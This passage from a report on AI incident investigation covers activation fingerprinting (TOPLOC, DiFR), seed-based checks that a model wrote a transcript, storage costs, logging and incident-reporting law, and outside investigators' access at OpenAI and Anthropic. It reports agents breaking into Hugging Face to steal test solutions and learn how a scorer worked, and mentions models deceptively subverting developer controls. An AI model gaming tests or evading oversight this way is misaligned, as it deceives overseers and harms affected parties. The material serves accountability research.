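An ordinary hash can show that nobody has changed a saved activation, but it doesn't work for comparing that activation with a recomputed one. Even tiny rounding differences between the two runs would produce completely different hashes. The comparison therefore needs a tolerance and a fingerprint that changes only slightly when the activations change slightly.

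*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) introduces such a fingerprint for customers who want to check that a hosting company is running the model it advertises. For every 32 tokens, the software takes the 128 largest values from the last layer's activations, because large values are less sensitive to rounding than values near zero. Storing each value with its position would take six bytes, so the software instead finds a polynomial that passes through all 128 points and stores its coefficients, at two bytes each. The fingerprint for each set of 32 tokens takes 258 bytes, or about eight bytes per token, which is roughly a thousandth of the space the full layer would need.

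To check the fingerprint, the investigator recomputes the activations and compares the 128 values. Computers store these values in a form of scientific notation, with an exponent for the rough size and a mantissa for the digits. The check fails if more than 38 exponents differ, or if the mantissas differ too much on average.

| Comparison in Ong and colleagues' tests | Exponents that differed, out of 128 |
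|---|---|
| Same model on different GPUs or with different attention software | At most 28 |
| Same model, but with an added system prompt | At least 67 |
| Different model | At least 125 |

With the limit at 38, the method made no errors in these tests. The researchers chose that limit after looking at some of the same results, which makes the lack of errors less impressive. But the gap between 28 and 67 is wide, so a somewhat different limit would probably also work.

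Ong and colleagues warn that minor changes to a prompt, or a little extra training, might not change the largest values enough to be detected. This is a serious weakness in an investigation, where the dispute might be about one sentence. The exact tokens should therefore also go into an ordinary hash chain, which would expose a change to even one letter.

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) uses random projections instead of the largest values. The recorder and the investigator apply the same projection, and the investigator measures the distance between the results. From two tokens, this method detected a 4-bit compressed version of the model with an AUROC above 0.999. It needed 25–75% less data than TOPLOC to reach the same accuracy.

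The hardware still affects the check. In a harder test, the researchers used different GPUs for the original run of a mixture-of-experts model and for the check, and tried to detect a compressed KV cache. Their method needed 7.25 bytes per token for near-perfect detection, compared with 32 for TOPLOC.

Someone also has to decide which differences are innocent. For the mixture-of-experts model, Karvonen and colleagues found that one popular program differed from their reference software about as much as a run with a compressed KV cache did. They left those runs out of their main comparison. In a dispute, a developer could argue for a tolerance wide enough to excuse almost any difference, so the parties should agree on the tolerance before an incident.

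A tolerance can also hide serious errors. *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels* (2026) tested such checks by introducing faults into GPU calculations. Four of the five kinds of fault in the last stage of the calculation went undetected in all 4,704 tests, even when they corrupted every output number. By contrast, comparing the calculation's inputs detected alterations in all 1,176 tests. These checks were for individual GPU operations, not activation fingerprints, but the lesson seems to apply to both. Investigators should check weights and tokens exactly and allow a tolerance only for activations.

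### Did the model really write this?

A matching fingerprint shows that the model would produce these activations when reading this text, but not that the model wrote it. Karvonen and colleagues call such a fingerprint a proof of "reconstructability" rather than "generation authenticity". If the developer replaced the agent's reasoning with something more flattering and computed new activations, those activations would match the new text. An outsider who held the original fingerprint could expose the replacement, but only if the recorder had deposited it before anyone had a reason to change the record.

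Karvonen and colleagues' second method checks the model's choice of words. A replay doesn't need the random seed, but this check does. The software gives each possible token i a total

zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T·gᵢ,

where ℓᵢ is the model's score, T is the temperature and gᵢ is a random number that depends on the seed. It then writes the token with the highest total.

For example, suppose the temperature is 1, the model gives "keep" a score of 2.0 and "delete" a score of 1.5, and the random numbers are −0.3 and 0.9. The totals are 1.7 and 2.4, so the software writes "delete". If the transcript has "keep" there instead, the 0.7 gap between the totals is probably too large for rounding to explain.

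In honest runs, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. At 98% agreement, a 20-token passage would average 0.4 mismatches. If mismatches were independent, the chance of five or more would be about 1 in 26,000, so a suspicious sentence with five mismatches would be worth investigating. But a 5-million-token run contains 250,000 such passages, and about ten of them would have five or more mismatches by chance. The check is therefore much better for testing a particular sentence than for searching a long transcript.

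The researchers didn't test rewritten sentences. Their closest experiment simulated a bug that, 1% of the time, picked at random from the model's 2 or 32 most likely tokens, regardless of their probabilities. The method detected both versions in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. In the mixture-of-experts model, the basic score couldn't distinguish the two-token version from the variation expected without the bug, but a score that gave more weight to rare, large differences could.

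This check adds only one number, the seed, to the record. The developer should deposit the seed before the run so that nobody can choose a more convenient one afterward. The check covers only what the model wrote, so instructions and tool results still need their own hashes.

### Whether this is the best use of a recorder

Even if nobody tampers with a log, the model it names may not be the one that ran. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test of companies hosting the open model Kimi K2, in which some hosted versions were only 61–72% similar to the reference version in how they called tools. They also describe a bug at Anthropic that for weeks prevented the software from choosing the most likely tokens. An investigator who replayed a transcript unaware of such a problem could blame the model for a fault in the software that ran it.

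A hash chain can show that the developer hasn't changed its log, and a fingerprint can show whether the text fits the model version named in the log. Suppose the developer says that an old version deleted the database and that it has since fixed the problem. If the fingerprints match the current version, that is evidence against the developer's account. Ong and colleagues' results suggest that fingerprinting would work well for completely different models, but two versions separated by a little extra training might be too similar to tell apart.

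For the company that processes 5 billion tokens a day, fingerprints of eight bytes per token would take up 40 gigabytes a day. Keeping six months of them in ordinary storage would cost about $150 a month, roughly 1/2,000 of the cost of storing one full layer of the 80-layer model. The output probabilities in the minimum set provide some of the same protection, so a company that already stores them gains less from adding fingerprints. A fingerprint is still worth adding for important runs because it measures the model's calculations more directly.

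Storing fingerprints may well be the best use of a recorder for companies that can replay their models. The fingerprints don't show why the agent acted, but they make a replay more trustworthy, and the replay can then supply all the activations. *Towards Computational Provenance* (2026) explores a different approach, in which a small model's choice of words carries evidence of its internal state. This could help when text circulates without its records, but the paper describes a separate, authenticated record as simpler and stronger where someone can store one.

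An outsider who can't run the model can't check the fingerprints, and letting only the developer check them would defeat much of the purpose of having them. Cryptographic proofs might eventually solve this. *TensorCommitments* (2026) proposes attaching a short cryptographic commitment to each internal state, so a customer can check a few proofs instead of rerunning the model. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) aims to let anyone with an ordinary processor check that a particular model and its hidden instructions produced a response, without revealing either.

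Such proofs can still be very slow to produce. In a large test in *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), it took about 13.9 hours to run the model in a form suitable for proof and prove 5 of the 163 parts of the calculation. Checking the proof took 46 seconds and didn't require the weights. A developer could produce proofs for a few disputed responses, but not for everything its agents write.

METR's investigators could not have checked any fingerprints from OpenAI's sealed model themselves. If OpenAI had given them raw activations instead, they could have used hashes deposited before the investigation to confirm that nobody had altered the files since, but not to confirm that the recorder had saved the right numbers.

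## Who must keep records now, and who may examine them?

AI laws in the European Union, California and New York require companies to keep certain logs or report certain incidents, but none mentions activations. The answers in the last column of this table are therefore interpretations that no regulator or court has confirmed.

| Rule | Applies from | Time limits | Could it cover activations? |
|---|---|---|---|
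| EU AI Act: automatic logs for high-risk systems | December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products | Keep logs for at least six months | Perhaps, if the system already logs them |
| EU AI Act: serious incidents involving high-risk systems | In practice, the same dates | Report within 15 days, or sooner for deaths and major disruption | As evidence, but not as a required record |
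| EU general-purpose AI code: serious incidents | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | First report within 2 to 15 days; keep documentation for five years | Perhaps, as part of the root-cause analysis |
| California's SB 53 | January 1, 2026 | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | Report within 72 hours | No |

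The first two EU rules were due to take effect in August 2026, but amendments that year postponed them.

### What European law counts as a log

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those used to screen job applicants or judge creditworthiness, to be able to record "events" automatically throughout their lifetime. The recorded events must help people identify risks, monitor the system after its release and check how it is operating. The Act lists minimum log contents only for facial recognition and other remote biometric identification systems. These contents include the time of each use and the input that led to a match.

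Article 12 doesn't exclude activations, but a company could serve all three purposes with an ordinary text log, so the article probably doesn't require them. The six-month rule could matter more. It applies to logs that the system generates automatically and the company controls. If a developer's hiring system already logged probe scores, the developer would probably have to keep them for six months. A bank that rents its model would have to keep its own logs, but it doesn't control the activations.

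Most of the incidents of 2026 would probably fall outside these rules. Office assistants and coding agents aren't normally high-risk systems, and the Act exempts much of the research and testing that companies do before releasing a system.

The company that supplies a high-risk system must investigate any serious incident involving that system. Under Article 73, it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This is the closest the Act comes to an order to preserve evidence. Replacing the model's weights would probably count as altering the system, but letting a buffer of activations expire probably wouldn't, because the system itself would stay the same.

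The developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents, whether or not anyone uses the model in a high-risk system. Under the EU's code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, these reports should include a root-cause analysis that describes the outputs that led to the incident and the factors that contributed to those outputs, including the inputs and any failures of safeguards. The model's internal representations could be one of those factors. But a company could also submit an analysis based entirely on the transcript, and the code gives the regulator no obvious reason to reject it.

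The EU's AI Office can also demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, and can appoint independent experts to help. The Act allows access through the developer's API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". That wording is broad enough to support a demand for a replay that shows the activations. This power may be more useful to investigators than any of the logging rules.

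### Incident reports in California and New York

California's SB 53 requires companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. These include cases where a model uses deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Activations could help a developer decide whether a model had been deceptive. But the report only has to include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The law doesn't require the developer to keep the evidence, though it does require developers to keep the unredacted versions of their published safety documents for five years.

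New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, follows the same approach, with a shorter deadline of 72 hours and a different state office. Developers can describe what happened within that time but can rarely explain why. Anthropic took about six weeks to replace its first explanation of the Mythos 5 incident with a better one, so a report filed within either state's deadline would probably have given the explanation that Anthropic later withdrew.

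### What METR asked for

California and New York leave incident investigations to the developer. On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion, METR proposed that outside researchers investigate such incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants AI companies to log their agents' misbehavior systematically and to have independent researchers lead, or at least thoroughly review, investigations of the worst cases.

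Some of METR's questions concern the incident itself, including which models took part, which safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning changed, whether the agents deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. The others concern the incident's origins, including whether particular training runs reinforced the behavior, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months and suggests a narrower one first to establish the basic facts.

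The table compares the access METR asked for with what two companies agreed to.

| METR's proposal | OpenAI, Hugging Face intrusion | Anthropic, four incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol only | Not specified in Anthropic's summary |
| Complete transcripts or environments | About 1,300 transcripts | Transcripts, including some from outside the incident period |
| Interview staff | Nine researchers | Employees, who may share confidential information |
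| Search the training data with AI classifiers | Outside the agreed scope | Not specified in Anthropic's summary |

For the most thorough investigations, METR also suggests removing parts of the training data and retraining, to see whether the behavior disappears. In The Decoder's account, METR doesn't request activations or ask developers to preserve the weights. But investigators can't run a model that its developer has deleted, so the first item on the list depends on somebody keeping the weights. A replay would also require access to the model's internals, which an ordinary API doesn't give. A future version of the proposal should explicitly request both preserved weights and access to the internals.

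### The terms at OpenAI

OpenAI chose the dates and agreed to the questions, including one it had asked METR and Redwood Research to add. It also selected the evidence, starting with about 285 transcripts from its own search for signs of the intrusion. Investigators who see only suspicious transcripts can't tell how the other agents behaved. On a later visit, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts, including some from the first set, using a simple search for any agent that had interacted with the main message board.

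METR checked the larger collection by picking 100 messages at random from the board and looking for the action that had written each one. It concluded that the agents in its transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. An outsider could check an activation record in the same way, by starting with events from an independent source and counting how many have matching activations.

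METR secured the right to describe the investigation's general scope and terms, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. OpenAI removed some context about how the main model had been trained and used, which would be essential for explaining where the behavior came from. METR said OpenAI had redacted nothing else important to METR's conclusions, except where the report noted it. OpenAI also commented on drafts, and in response the investigators made corrections and changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone. They took no payment, though OpenAI supplied the computing credits.

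### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have since announced longer-term arrangements in which outside evaluators work inside the company. These evaluators mainly assess risks before anything goes wrong, but they could also be the first outsiders to get access to the evidence after an incident.

In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. Сизов (2026) describes the arrangement in a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to the researchers as they would to colleagues. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in a few categories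 agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

The architecture category could easily apply to raw activations, because they reveal a model's dimensions. METR could probably still publish a probe's findings and error rate, but other researchers could not check the result.

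OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, announced on November 16, involves four organizations with more limited access. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert their developer's controls, and whether the reasoning behind such attempts would be detectable. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes more of the terms, including that OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Under these terms, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can verify it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

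The nonprofit research lab Transluce has a six-week pilot to review OpenAI's alignment tests. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce staff will have access to at least one internal-only model, raw chains of thought and many old transcripts. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access, and Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI declined. Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models, but its full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The model responsible for most of the Hugging Face intrusion was internal-only, so under the same terms, outside investigators could not have published their results about it.

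Of the four projects, only Goodfire's explicitly covers model internals. Its interpretability researchers will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. They will publish some of what they learn, but their main audience is OpenAI's staff, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date for misbehavior that the company's own tests may have missed. It can set its own priorities within the agreed access and sample from saved versions of the model. METR's access is closer to what an incident investigator needs, because saved versions from different stages of training could show when a behavior first appeared.

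### Is an invited investigation independent?

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff and no authority over Anthropic that the company can't revoke. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that its shared research center also hosts some of these companies' employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to recuse itself under the rules for financial auditors. A month after the essay appeared, Anthropic gave up its right to block METR's reports, but it can still end the arrangement.

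Critics of OpenAI's program object mainly to its limits. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September that evaluators would have "employee-like access", but Transluce says its own access isn't comparable to that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four organizations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so an employee who wants to report a missing log might reasonably decide to keep quiet.

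OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) also says there are no standards for access or reporting, and no settled way to pay for independent evaluation. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. A firm with that much at stake in a partnership has a reason not to upset its partner. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people.

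Invited investigators have already improved on the companies' own accounts, which is the best reply to the critics. In July, according to The Decoder, OpenAI reported that its agents had broken into Hugging Face to steal solutions to a test. METR and Redwood found that most of the agents were mainly trying to learn how an automated scorer worked, a motive that hiding the solutions better wouldn't remove. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* acknowledges that the outside work informed its own analysis.

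Anthropic's case is more striking because the company benefited before the investigation started. While assembling files to share with METR, it came across the transcripts containing its fourth incident, which its own search had missed.

These examples show that an invited investigation can be valuable when the company cooperates. The critics worry about companies that don't, and these examples can't settle that concern. OpenAI invited the investigators back twice when their data proved inadequate, but it could have refused.

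GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter and clear ways to escalate disputes. These would make it harder for a company to quietly withdraw access after bad news. But the paper addresses its recommendations to developers, who would still have to agree to them.

### Who should hold the data?

The developer is the obvious party to store activation records, but it may also have the strongest reason to get rid of them. Giving all the records to a regulator would remove that conflict of interest, but it would also create a large collection of private conversations that hackers could steal.

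A reasonable compromise would be for the developer to keep the encrypted record and deposit its fingerprints with an outsider. Fingerprints can't stop the developer from destroying the record, so for serious incidents the law could require the developer to give an investigator a copy.

A company's duty to preserve evidence should begin when anyone there first suspects an incident. California gives companies 15 days to report one, but the buffer in the minimum set proposed earlier keeps activations for only seven. A company could therefore report on time after its recorder had automatically deleted the activations. The company should also preserve the exact weights, any adapters, the software that ran the model, and the probes or other tools needed to interpret the activations. It could restrict access to a dangerous model, as OpenAI did, but shouldn't be allowed to delete the model until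 the investigation ends.

Somebody outside the company also needs the power to enforce this. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist, proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board in 2017, modeled on the National Transportation Safety Board. Such a body could choose its own cases, order companies to preserve evidence, and publish its findings without their permission. It would need secure computers and staff who can run large models on them, or it would have to rely on the developer's tools.

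The United States has tried something similar for cybersecurity. The Cyber Safety Review Board, created in 2022, investigated how hackers linked to China had used a stolen Microsoft key to read US officials' email. Microsoft had published a likely explanation for how the key was stolen, but admitted that it no longer had the logs to prove it. In its 2024 report, the board said that Microsoft had corrected this explanation only after repeated questioning. The board had no power to compel evidence, which suggests that persistent outsiders with official status can achieve a lot without it. But the government dismissed the board's members in January 2025. An AI board would be safer from this if Congress created it by statute.

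### Activations in court

US courts can already order companies to preserve data for a lawsuit. In May 2025, the court hearing The New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to keep ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. Activations are a harder case because most companies never save them, but there is a precedent. In *Columbia Pictures v. Bunnell* (2007), a federal court in California ruled that data held only briefly in a server's memory counted as electronically stored information, and ordered a file-sharing website to start keeping it. Someone could make the same argument about activations in a GPU's memory. A judge would have to weigh the cost, which was modest for the website's visitor logs and could be enormous for a full activation record.

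A developer's ability to replay the model's computation would affect whether a court could penalize it for losing activations. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a court can impose sanctions for lost electronic data only if the data can't be restored or replaced. A developer that had deleted the activations but kept the tokens and weights could offer to recompute them, but it would lose this defense if it had deleted the weights too.

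The file would probably be easy to admit as evidence, because federal rules let a qualified person certify a copy by its hash. The interpretation would be much harder to defend, because an expert witness has to show that a method is reliable, and judges commonly ask whether anyone has tested it and how often it is wrong. A probe with a measured false alarm rate on closely matched transcripts might pass. An NLA description of what an agent intended would be hard to defend under cross-examination, since nobody has measured how often NLAs are wrong about motives. A judge might reasonably let an expert testify that the activations contained information about a warning, but not that the agent had chosen to ignore it.
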